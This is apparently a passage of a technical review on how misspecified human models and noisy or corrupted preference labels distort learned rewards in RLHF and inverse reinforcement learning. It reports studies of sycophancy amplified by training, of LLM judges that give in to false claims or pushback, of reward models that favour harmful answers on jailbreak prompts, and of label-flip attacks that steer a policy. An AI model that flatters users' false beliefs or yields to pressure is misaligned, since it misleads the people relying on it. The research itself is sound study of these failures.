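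Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students, mostly from high-income families, on college admissions. Information about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, is a slight nuisance to most users and very valuable to the rest. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit from seeing it and 20% gain 10. The average effect is a gain of 1.2, but 80% of the labels favor the response without the information, and the fitted gap is −1.39. The labels record which response each user prefers, but not how strongly.

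The learned reward doesn't always follow the majority either. Suppose evaluators value three answers as follows.

| Share of evaluators | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 45% | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A has the highest average value, and 55% of evaluators prefer it to each of the others. But everyone prefers B to C, so B's average win rate is 72.5% while A's is 55%, and the learned reward ranks B first. If the designer drops C from the dataset, A comes first again. The choice between two good answers can therefore depend on which bad answer the dataset includes. Evaluators who favor A could also put it first if they all falsely claimed to prefer C to B.

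Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of the average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

One of their simulations shows how badly uneven noise can distort the ranking. The options have average values between 0 and 1. Those below 0.8 are easy to judge. Each of the others is worth either twice its average or nothing, with equal probability, depending on a variable that the reward model doesn't receive. The learned reward closely followed the Borda count, which ranks an option with an average value of 0.9 the same as one worth 0.4.

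Designers create hidden context when they pool labels collected for different purposes. In the HH-RLHF dataset, some evaluators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on these labels and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 3.7% of the time. The rate was 52.4% for the model trained only on helpfulness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

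They also trained models that give each answer a range of possible scores. Ranking answers by the bottom of the range cut the jailbreak rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. This works when a low score on one aim should be enough to reject an answer. It wouldn't help with the Pell Grant information, because the students who don't need that information give it the lowest scores.

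### From the learned reward to the policy

Training a policy usually maximizes the learned reward minus a penalty for moving away from the *base policy*, which is the model before this stage of training. The penalty is a weight τ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If π₀(y) is the base policy's probability of giving answer y and π(y) is the new policy's, training maximizes

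Σ π(y)r(y) − τ Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. The derivative with respect to π(y), which is r(y) − τ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) − τ, must therefore be the same for every answer. Solving for π gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ).

Training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(gap/τ). If the base policy gives only these two answers, each half the time, the trained policy gives A with the following probabilities.

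| Penalty weight τ | True gap of 1 | Gap of 0.57, from flips | Gap of −0.5, from the length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 63.9% | 37.8% |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 75.7% | 26.9% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.7% |

Weakening the penalty compensates for a gap that has shrunk but makes a reversed gap worse. In this example, multiplying τ by 0.57 completely undoes the effect of the flips. Kallus gets the same result by fixing the KL divergence instead of the penalty weight, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number then doesn't change the best policy.

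Lowering τ also amplifies the effect of small biases. In the stress example, the gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by 1.1 when τ = 1 and by 3.3 when τ = 0.1.

### When training amplifies a bias

A real policy chooses among a huge number of answers, so the question is whether the high-scoring ones tend to have the unwanted feature. Shapira and colleagues work this out for sycophancy. Let g(y) be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. They show that training changes the rate of endorsement by

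Cov(g, exp(r/τ)) / Z,

where the covariance is taken over the base policy's answers and Z is the average of exp(r/τ) over the same answers. Endorsement becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive. Because g is either 0 or 1, the change also equals

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the base policy's rate of endorsement, m₁ is the average of exp(r/τ) among endorsing answers, and m₀ is the average among the rest. When the penalty is strong, the change is close to p(1 − p)/τ times the difference in average reward.

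Suppose the base policy endorses a false belief 20% of the time, and every answer that endorses it scores 0.2 higher than every answer that corrects it. Training raises the endorsement rate to 23% with τ = 1 and to 65% with τ = 0.1.

When scores vary within each group, the direction of the change can depend on the penalty, because exponentials give extra weight to the highest scores. For example, suppose all endorsing answers score 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% are excellent and score 3. Endorsement has the higher average score, and training with τ = 2 makes it more common. With a weaker penalty, τ = 1, the excellent corrections get enough extra weight to make endorsement rarer. The effect of light training on a policy may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of heavier training.

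Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap back to bias in the labels. They measure this bias as the average log-odds that an endorsing answer beats a correction, which can be negative even if endorsing answers usually win. Suppose an endorsing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the endorsement is absurd. Endorsing answers win 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the learned reward is higher on average for corrections. This link between labels and reward is exact only if the labels fit the assumed choice model. Otherwise, the bias has to be large compared with the model's fitting error to guarantee a reward gap in the same direction.

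The researchers tested how often public reward models favor answers that endorse the user's view. They used factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 endorsing answers and 64 corrections, then scored them with the reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers from another language model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, endorsement became more common on the prompts where the reward favored it and rarer on the others, as the theory predicts. However, the endorsing answers and corrections were generated with different instructions, so some of the difference in their scores may reflect length or tone.

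Their proposed correction subtracts τ ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of endorsing answers whenever that number is positive. In the example with a constant advantage of 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 and the rate of endorsement returns to 20%. They prove that the corrected policy is the closest to the policy that uncorrected training would produce, among all policies that endorse false beliefs no more often than the base policy. The correction doesn't remove the base policy's existing sycophancy. It also needs a way to detect false beliefs and endorsements of them, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes. They didn't test the correction, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

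### Directional errors that do little harm

A bonus smaller than the true gap doesn't reverse the order. If B were only 100 words longer than A, the fitted gap would be 0.5 and A would still win 62% of the time.

The bonus cancels when both answers are the same length, because only the difference in length affects the choice. But a dataset of only such pairs contains no information about the value of length, so the reward model's scores for longer or shorter answers depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

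A bias also has little effect if the base policy's answers hardly vary in the relevant feature, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a model that is confident of the facts whatever the user believes. With the same reward advantage of 0.2 and τ = 0.1, a base rate of 1% rises to only 7%, while a base rate of 20% rises to 65%. Strong optimization removes this protection, and at τ = 0.02 the 1% base rate rises to 99.6%.

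Finally, the overvalued feature may be harmless. If evaluators overvalue a friendly greeting, the policy will learn to greet people, but this loses no true reward unless the greeting displaces something better. When greetings are unrelated to quality in the base policy, the exponential splits into one factor for the greeting and another for quality, so the bias doesn't change the quality of the answers at a given τ. If the designer fixes the KL divergence instead, adding greetings uses up part of the allowed divergence and leaves less for improving the answers.

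## How far each wrong model distorts the reward: simulated evaluators

The algebra that works for a single pair of answers becomes unmanageable when an evaluator plans many steps ahead, because a mistake about one step changes the value of every step before it. Researchers therefore simulate evaluators. They choose a true reward, program an evaluator with a known fault, run a learning algorithm on the evaluator's behavior, and compare the learned reward with the true one.

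Experiments with real people can't easily replace simulations. As Chan and colleagues point out, researchers can't assign someone a single bias, since people have many at once, including some that nobody has discovered. Asking people for their true reward doesn't help much either, because the same biases may distort their answers. Simulations show how much damage a fault would do if people had it, but not whether people have it.

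### Treating a biased planner as a noisy one

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Every action had two possible results, with random probabilities. Three of the states gave a reward, and each reward could take four values, which gives 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. The learner received a record of a simulated person's actions over 3, 15 or 30 steps. It started with equal probabilities for all 64 candidates and updated them exactly by Bayes' rule, so none of the errors could come from approximations in the calculation.

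Damage was measured by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner finally gives to the true reward. Before the learner sees any data, that probability is 1/64, so the log loss is 4.16. The loss falls to 0.69 if the learner raises the probability to 50%. If the probability drops to 0.1%, the loss rises to 6.9, and the learner would have done better to ignore the data.

That can happen when the learner assumes the Boltzmann model and the person has one of the biases described earlier, such as myopia or optimism. For example, a person in a grid world who looks only four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is more than four steps away. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. The loss from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between biases.

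Some of the damage comes from the value of β, which Chan and colleagues fixed at 10 for this comparison. At β = 0, the Boltzmann model treats all behavior as random, so the learner keeps its original probabilities and has a loss of 4.16. A learner with the best β for the data would never do worse than that on average. The experiment shows the harm of ignoring a bias while also assuming the person is very reliable.

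The learner usually did much better than with the Boltzmann model if it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the size wrong. It also did better when it confused two forms of myopia, assuming a low discount factor for someone with a short horizon or the reverse. This is encouraging because the size of a bias is hard to measure. Thaler, for instance, found discount rates that varied greatly with the delay. However, the Boltzmann model might have compared better if it had used a lower β.

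### Errors that reveal more than perfect choices

Chan and colleagues also tested learners that knew a person's bias exactly. With 30 steps of behavior, the learner did better with a biased person than with a perfectly rational one for at least one setting of every type of error except loss aversion. Optimism with ω = 3.16 gave the best results, and the illusion-of-control formula with n = 0.1 came second. At that setting, the formula describes the opposite of the illusion, because the person believes that chances of 80% and 20% are about 53% and 47%.

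Biased behavior can be more informative because a rational person often does the same thing under many different rewards. *Mutual information* measures this:

I = H(reward) − H(reward | behavior).

H(reward) is the learner's uncertainty about the reward before seeing any behavior, and H(reward | behavior) is the uncertainty that remains given how the person acts in every state. Their difference, I, is at most ln 64 = 4.16 when there are 64 equally likely rewards. It is zero if the person acts the same way under all 64.

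Suppose one action has an unknown positive reward and the other has a reward of zero. A rational person always takes the action with the positive reward, so a learner can't infer the size of the reward from their choices. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 takes that action 73% of the time if the reward is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3, so a learner that knows β can infer the reward from the frequency. The learner may still need a lot of data, since rewards of 9 and 10 produce frequencies of 99.988% and 99.995%.

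The same thing happened in a driving simulation where a car had to merge into a lane with two slower cars. The four candidate rewards differed in how heavily they penalized departures from a preferred speed. The driver planned a few steps ahead, made the first move and then planned again. The learner was given the number of steps the driver planned ahead.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss (1.39 before any data) | Similarity of learned and true reward (1 = same direction) | Return from driving by the learned reward (1 = best) |
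|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the other cars whatever their reward, so the learner found out almost nothing about that reward. With shorter horizons, the drivers who cared most about speed left the road to overtake. Sorting four rewards into two equal groups reduces the log loss by ln 2 = 0.69, which is almost exactly the improvement with a three-step horizon.

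The last two columns come from a different algorithm, which had the advantage of starting its search at the true reward. They show that an inaccurate reward doesn't always cause much regret. At seven steps, the learned reward pointed in a very different direction from the true one, yet driving according to it earned 86% of the best possible return. At five steps, the return was higher than at three, although the learned reward was less accurate.

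*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to infer rewards from behavior, using simulated demonstrations whose true rewards were known, so it didn't need a formula for the bias. In one test, the demonstrator was a robot arm that circled a point away from its real goal. A policy trained on the inferred reward closed 93% of the distance to the goal, compared with 96% for one trained on the true reward, while methods that assume competent demonstrators made no progress. As long as the behavior still determined the goal, the network handled systematic errors better than heavy random noise.

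That accuracy required 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 labeled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 labels each, the policy closed only half the distance. The method also assumes that people will err the same way after deployment as they did during training.

### When the model is only slightly wrong

Chan's experiments mostly compare a correct model with a badly wrong one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward. They measured model error as the KL divergence between the person's real and assumed behavior, and reward error as the squared distance between the reward's true and learned parameters. Their learner picks the single reward that makes the data most probable.

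When actions are continuous, a tiny error in the human model can provably cause a large error in the learned reward. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and under every reward, but whose true reward is so far from the learned one that the squared error is more than half the largest possible.

The example from Hong and colleagues resembles a dial that turns from 0 to 1. The unknown parameter θ is also between 0 and 1, and high settings give the most reward when θ is high. The learner sees one action, a setting of exactly 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but people with such a low θ greatly overvalue a very narrow range of settings around 1. The range can be so narrow that this error hardly changes their overall behavior. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice,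 because the error has to occur exactly at the recorded actions.

They then prove a reassuring result under an extra assumption, called *strong log-concavity*. It requires the log-probability of every action, plotted against the reward parameters, to curve downward everywhere by at least some amount c. In that case,

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × model error,

where the model error is averaged over the states that the person visits.

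With plenty of data, the learned reward fits at least as well as the true reward under the assumed model. The difference in average log-probability can't exceed the model error, since no reward can fit better than a perfect description of the person. Because of the curvature, moving a distance d from the best-fitting reward lowers the average log-probability by at least (c/2)d². So if the model error is small, the true reward must be close to the learned one.

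The length bonus in the earlier example behaves this way. When answer B is 300 words longer than A, the model error is 0.27 and the squared error in the reward gap is 2.25. When B is 100 words longer, these fall to 0.028 and 0.25. Because the bound is on the squared error, halving the bound on the error in the reward gap requires cutting the model error to a quarter.

The assumption fails if an action is attractive at both low and high values of a parameter but not in between. Hong and colleagues give an example in which going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6. If the person goes up, the learner could infer the wrong range for θ.

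They also bound the model error for two biases. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the learner assumes γ̃,

model error ≤ 2·A·R·|γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)],

where A is the number of actions and R the largest reward. If instead the person has mistaken beliefs about what actions do,

model error ≤ 2·A·R·Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where Δ is the largest total difference between the believed and assumed probabilities for any action. Both bounds shrink to zero along with the bias, but they are very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the myopia bound is 167. For comparison, the model error is only 1.6 if a person always takes the same one of five actions and the model assumes a random choice.

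In three grid worlds, a simulated person could take a safe reward of 1 or risk a longer trip past lava to a goal worth 3, and the learner had to infer the value of the goal. Some simulated people underestimated the 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction, while others discounted the future too steeply. When the learner's model of the person was slightly wrong, the error in the inferred reward was small, and it grew less than proportionally as the model error increased.

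The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's position. Some simulated players misjudged the power of the sideways thrusters, and others hadn't finished learning to play.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a near-optimal player and mixed in more and more of the imitation policy. As the mixture approached the human behavior, the error in the inferred position fell. But mixing in a policy trained on the players' own behavior guarantees that the model improves steadily, whereas a designer who adds a plausible bias may make the model worse.

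### Why the same mistake can look harmless or disastrous

Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model can be worse than none, while Hong and colleagues found that small model errors do little harm. The findings differ partly because the errors differ in size, and partly because log loss penalizes misplaced confidence and squared error doesn't.

Suppose there are 64 candidate values for a goal, evenly spaced from 1 to 4. The learner gives 99.9% probability to the value next to the true one and splits the remaining 0.1% equally among the other 63. Most designers would be happy with the learner's best guess, which has a squared error of 0.002, but not with its certainty, which raises the log loss to 11, far worse than the 4.16 of a learner with no data.

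The tests also differ in whether they change the person or the learner's model. Hong and colleagues made the person more biased in their simulations while keeping the model the same, but in the ten-person test they improved the model and kept the behavior the same. Chan and colleagues also kept the person the same when they varied how large a bias the learner assumed. Tests that change only the model are closer to a designer's situation, because the evaluators already have their biases.

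*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that squared distance can be a poor guide to how much an error in the reward matters. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 produces a huge squared distance without changing which policy is best, while reversing the sign of a very small reward produces a tiny distance even though the best policy becomes the worst. The paper therefore uses a measure that ignores scale. It removes differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, scales both rewards to length 1, and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if the rankings are opposite.

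A tiny change in an evaluator's behavior can reverse the learned reward. If the evaluator picks A over B 50.1% of the time, the fitted gap is 0.004, and at 49.9% it is −0.004. This measure ignores scale, so it puts these two rewards as far apart as possible. But if the true gap is 0.004, acting on the wrong reward loses only 0.004, so squared distance reflects the regret better in this case.

### Which faults the standard models tolerate

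Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which faults leave the learned reward usable, assuming unlimited demonstrations and a learner that can assign any reward to any step.

A model that assumes perfect choices works only if the person makes no mistakes. With the Boltzmann model, the learned reward still has the same best policies as the true one as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. This condition holds for a person who occasionally slips at random, but not for a short-sighted person who usually goes for the nearest reward.

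If the designer needs the learned reward to rank all policies correctly, not just the best ones, the only harmless error in the Boltzmann model is a wrong β. *Maximum causal entropy* is a related model in which people value randomness as well as reward. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the only harmless error in that model is a wrong weight on randomness. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the wrong level of randomness is harmless because it only rescales the reward.

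None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about what actions do. For example, suppose a person can receive 90 now and pay back 100 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the repayment feels like 90, so the person doesn't care whether they take the loan. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.95 infers from this indifference that the repayment is only 94.7. If 0.95 is the factor the person would endorse on reflection, each loan really costs them 5, but the learned reward assigns it no cost. The loss grows with the size of the loan and can outweigh everything else the person cares about.

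Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that even when the two discount factors are almost equal, some true rewards still lead to errors of about 0.5 on their scale, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the true and learned rewards. The same is true when the two sets of beliefs about what actions do are almost equal.

These theorems are consistent with the results for grid worlds and Lunar Lander because they concern the worst case among all possible rewards, while the learner in the experiments had only one unknown number to find. The possible rewards include ones with enormous gains and losses that nearly cancel, such as a huge loan and its repayment. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidate rewards may restore some tolerance for error, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward. A slightly wrong discount factor may therefore distort a simple reward with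 a few meaningful parameters less than it distorts a neural network that can represent almost any reward.

### Options the person never had

A learner can also be wrong about what else the person could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, bigger bag. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both bags concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

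This kind of error can make the learner infer the opposite of the true reward. Suppose a person's only routes cross 9 or 10 squares of lava, and they choose 9. The learner starts with equal probabilities that they gain or lose 1 unit of reward per square, and assumes β = 1. With the correct two options, it assigns 73% probability to the person disliking lava. If it wrongly models the options as 9, 3 and 1, it assigns 99.97% probability to them liking lava, because they seem to have rejected two routes with much less of it.

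Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four grid worlds with lava and a goal worth 2 units. The simulated person demonstrated their best available route, and the learner assumed they had chosen from a different set of routes. The researchers compared the resulting policy with that of a learner that saw the same demonstration and knew the real set of routes.

| Learner's mistake about the available routes | Person had the best route | Average regret |
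|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds imaginary options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds imaginary options | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake often didn't change the policy's performance. A few cases with very high regret account for the high average in the last row, where the worst case had a regret of 24.7. With only 24 cases and such extreme results, that average is very uncertain.

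The first two rows are mirror images because swapping the real and assumed sets reverses the sign of the regret if the person would choose the same route from either set. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if both arrangements are equally likely. Designers probably don't make both mistakes equally often, since it is easier to overlook a real limit on what someone could do than to invent one.

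The researchers suggest erring towards a larger set of assumed options. This works well if the best option was available to the person. But in the lava example, even with the real ten-square route added to its list, the learner still assigns a 99.9% probability to the person liking lava, because the list also includes the two imaginary routes.

They also tested a more natural error, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal and so missed one that avoided the lava entirely. This error produced a regret of 0.67. Comparisons between two displayed answers avoid this problem because the options are known. The problem can return when people edit an answer, since a light edit may mean that the rest was good or that the editor had no time to rewrite it.

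### Simulated teachers who compare clips

The studies described so far used demonstrations. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark for learning from comparisons, with two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. A simulated teacher compared short clips, and the algorithm learned a reward from those comparisons and trained a policy on it. The score was the policy's true return divided by that of a policy trained on the true reward or, for the robot arms, the success rate.

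One teacher always preferred the clip with more reward. The others each had one change:

- choosing by the Boltzmann model with β = 1
- reversing 10% of labels
- giving more weight to the end of the clip, with a factor of 0.9 per step
- calling a tie when the clips were about equally good
- skipping a comparison when neither clip was good enough.

Both algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did poorly with the Boltzmann teacher and the one that reversed labels. Treating each label as only 95% certain during training made little difference. On the four-legged robot, allowing ties and skipped comparisons worked better than forcing a choice with perfect labels, so it may be worth offering evaluators those options.

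These results are consistent with the finding that random flips average out, because that takes many labels, and Lee and colleagues allowed at most 2,000 comparisons for the walking robots. The clips also came from the policy during training, so early mistakes could affect which behavior the teacher saw later.

The same β produces different amounts of noise in different tasks, because its effect depends on the units of the reward. With β = 1, the teacher is right 52% of the time if the total rewards of two clips differ by 0.1 and almost always right if they differ by 10. The "myopic" teacher favors the end of the clip, giving 65% of the weight to the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip, which resembles the effect of endings on memory. The myopic planners in the other studies instead undervalue whatever comes late.

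### Damage by type of error

The table groups the results by measure, with the most harmful error first in each group.

| Wrong assumption, or fault in the labels | Setting | Measure | Damage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person had better options, and lacked some real ones | Four lava grids | Regret | 2.06 on average, 24.7 at worst | Freedman and colleagues |
| Person considered routes that don't end at the goal | One lava grid | Regret | 0.67 | Freedman and colleagues |
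| Wrong options, but person had the best one | Four lava grids | Regret | −0.04 to 0.04 on average | Freedman and colleagues |
| Biased person is Boltzmann with β = 10 | Random decision problems | Log loss | Can be worse than not learning | Chan and colleagues |
| Right type of bias, wrong size | Random decision problems | Log loss | Usually less than with the Boltzmann model | Chan and colleagues |
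| Slightly wrong discount factor or dynamics | Any reward allowed, worst case | Distance that ignores scale, 0 to 1 | About 0.5 or more | Skalse and Abate |
| Wrong β | Any reward allowed, unlimited data | Distance that ignores scale, 0 to 1 | 0 | Skalse and Abate |
| Wrong discount factor or dynamics | One unknown number, grids and Lunar Lander | Squared error | Small when the model error is small | Hong and colleagues |
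| 10% of labels reversed, or β = 1 | Four robot tasks, limited labels | Return or success rate | Often poor | Lee and colleagues |

Only rows from the same study that use the same measure can be ranked. A regret of 2.06 is large in a world where the goal is worth 2, but it can't be converted into log loss, which also depends on how many rewards the learner considered. The worst case over all rewards can't be used to estimate the average over a few grid worlds. The severity of the settings can't be compared either, because a flip rate of 10% and a discount factor of 0.9 have no common unit.

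None of the simulated evaluators in the table preferred long, flattering or confident answers. These preferences matter for language models, but the experiments can't show how much damage they do.

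## Corrupting labels on purpose: evidence from language models

Nobody can write down the true reward for a chatbot's answers, so most researchers who study label errors in language models start from existing preference data. They corrupt some of the labels according to a rule they choose, train a reward model on the result, and compare it with one trained on the original labels. The difference shows the effect of the added errors, although the original labels contain errors too.

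The usual measure of a reward model is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers shows how strongly the model separates them. A third measure is the graded quality of the answers the model picks from many new ones.

### Reversed choices that people fail to notice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, first tested whether evaluators would notice if someone reversed their labels. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After 10 of the comparisons, a new page showed the answer the worker had picked and asked why it was better, but four of those times it showed the rejected answer instead. The workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.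 In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, 87% of swaps went unnoticed.

One worker picked an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The next page instead showed the rejected answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and the worker praised it as "specific and accurate". The explanation fitted the swapped answer in 42 cases and was too vague to fit either answer in 71. In 69 cases it fitted the answer the person had chosen, even though that answer was no longer on the screen. Someone who compared those 69 explanations with both answers could still have discovered the swap.

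The page showed only one answer, and swaps would be easier to notice if both stayed in view. The study also concerns errors introduced after the evaluator has made a judgment, for example by a software bug. Wu mentions such a bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with ratings from GPT-4. Nobody noticed it for months, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

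Language models that act as judges have a related weakness. Wu falsely told 15 of them, in a calm tone, that they had chosen the other answer. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the claim 4% to 33% of the time. Some of the objections depended on the model's written reasons still being in the conversation. Without those reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When the user instead disagreed with the model's choice and asked it to reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

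### Reversing labels at random

Wu then reversed up to half of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF at random and trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 with 20%, and 4.5 with 30%. Its accuracy fell to chance, a drop of 17.4 points, only when 50% of labels were reversed.

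The score gap shrank much faster. Wu estimates that it halved with 16% of labels reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Accuracy barely moved because random flips shrink gaps without changing which answer is ahead. With an ideal fit, flipping a share ε of labels multiplies small gaps by about 1 − 2ε and shrinks large ones even more, so the gap should halve by the time 25% of labels are flipped. The larger model's figure is higher than that, but Wu tested no rate between 30% and 50%, so the 33% depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

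Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while many verdicts change. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Many of these pairs probably had nearly equal scores, so even retraining on clean labels might change their verdicts.

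These percentages count only the errors that Wu added. Wu estimates that HH-RLHF already contained 10% to 15% noise, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39%. Reversing 16% of the labels at random would also correct some existing errors, so the total would rise to about 25% on Wu's estimate and 43% on the other.

The correlation between scores and length also rose, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed, then fell to 0.15 with 50% reversed. Wu reports a final figure of 0.39, but that is a rank correlation, so it isn't comparable with the 0.16. It does show that a model trained on pure noise still tended to rank longer answers higher. The model can't have learned this from the labels, because with half of them reversed at random they favor neither long nor short answers. The tendency more likely comes from the network itself,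 where length may have some arbitrary effect on the output that shows up once nothing else separates the answers.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports another preference for length that the labels don't explain. The preferred texts in its training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707), yet the reward model's scores correlated positively with length (0.53) on a separate benchmark.

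### Reversing close pairs and clear pairs

Wu then reversed 30% of the labels again, this time choosing them by score gap. One version reversed labels for the pairs with the smallest gaps, and the other for the pairs with the largest.

| Labels reversed | Test pairs that the smaller model ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|
| 30% at random | 20% |
| 30%, the clearest pairs | 23% |
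| 30%, the closest pairs | 40% |
| 50% at random | 44% |

Reversing the closest pairs nearly eliminated the score gap in both reward models, while reversing the clearest pairs left most of it. Wu attributes this to the reward model learning disproportionately from close pairs. If so, this is a problem, because evaluators are also most likely to make mistakes on close pairs.

But simple algebra predicts the opposite. Suppose the reward depends on a single quality with a true weight of 1, and the two answers differ in that quality by 0.2 in 30% of pairs, by 1 in 40%, and by 3 in 30%. With β = 1, reversing every label in the closest group lowers the fitted weight only to 0.97. Reversing every label in the clearest group lowers it to −0.45, so the reward model would prefer the worse answer in every pair.

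A large network might avoid this by learning that one recognizable kind of pair follows a reversed rule, without applying the rule to other pairs. The result could also depend on how close pairs are defined. Wu doesn't specify which model's scores define them, or whether a pair counts as close when the model confidently disagrees with the label. The result is good evidence that the location of errors matters, but it needs replication before anyone concludes that close pairs are always the vulnerable ones. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that exploit differences between pairs, steering a policy towards a chosen target by reversing a small, selected set of labels.

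### Choosing the best of many answers

To test whether corrupted scores lead to worse answers, Wu had a language model generate 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the answer it scored highest out of N, with N ranging from 1 to 64 (*best-of-N*), and the clean reward model graded the selected answer. Selecting with the clean model raised the grade by 0.335 over a random answer. The gain shrank as corruption increased and was about zero with 50% of labels reversed.

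Each corrupted model gave its chosen answers higher and higher scores as it had more answers to choose from. That would happen even if the scores were random, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of eight. A developer who watched only those scores would wrongly conclude that the answers were steadily improving.

The weakness of this test is that it treats the clean reward model's scores as the true reward. That model was trained on the original HH-RLHF labels, so it shares whatever biases those labels contain. In the condition without corruption, it also scores its own choices, which guarantees a gain. The test therefore measures how far corruption moves the choices away from the clean model's choices, but provides little evidence of how much true reward is lost.

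### Shifting ratings without reversing them

Some datasets also record how much better one answer is, and an evaluator can get that wrong while still preferring the right answer. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, studied this with HelpSteer2, which has ratings from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to +3 (much better). Their reward model learns the boundaries between ratings along with the scores. If s is the reward gap and ζₖ is the boundary above rating k, then

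P(rating ≤ k) = σ(ζₖ − s).

They corrupted the ratings in two ways. They call the first "systematic shift noise", but the shifts have no consistent direction. Each affected rating moved one level up or down with equal probability, unless that would take it off the end of the scale. A rating of +1 could become 0, which is a tie, or +2, but never a preference for the other answer. The second method replaced a rating with a random draw from all seven levels, which reverses a preference three times in seven.

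The table shows the average accuracy on RewardBench, a set of pairs with a known better answer.

| Share of ratings altered | Shifted by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

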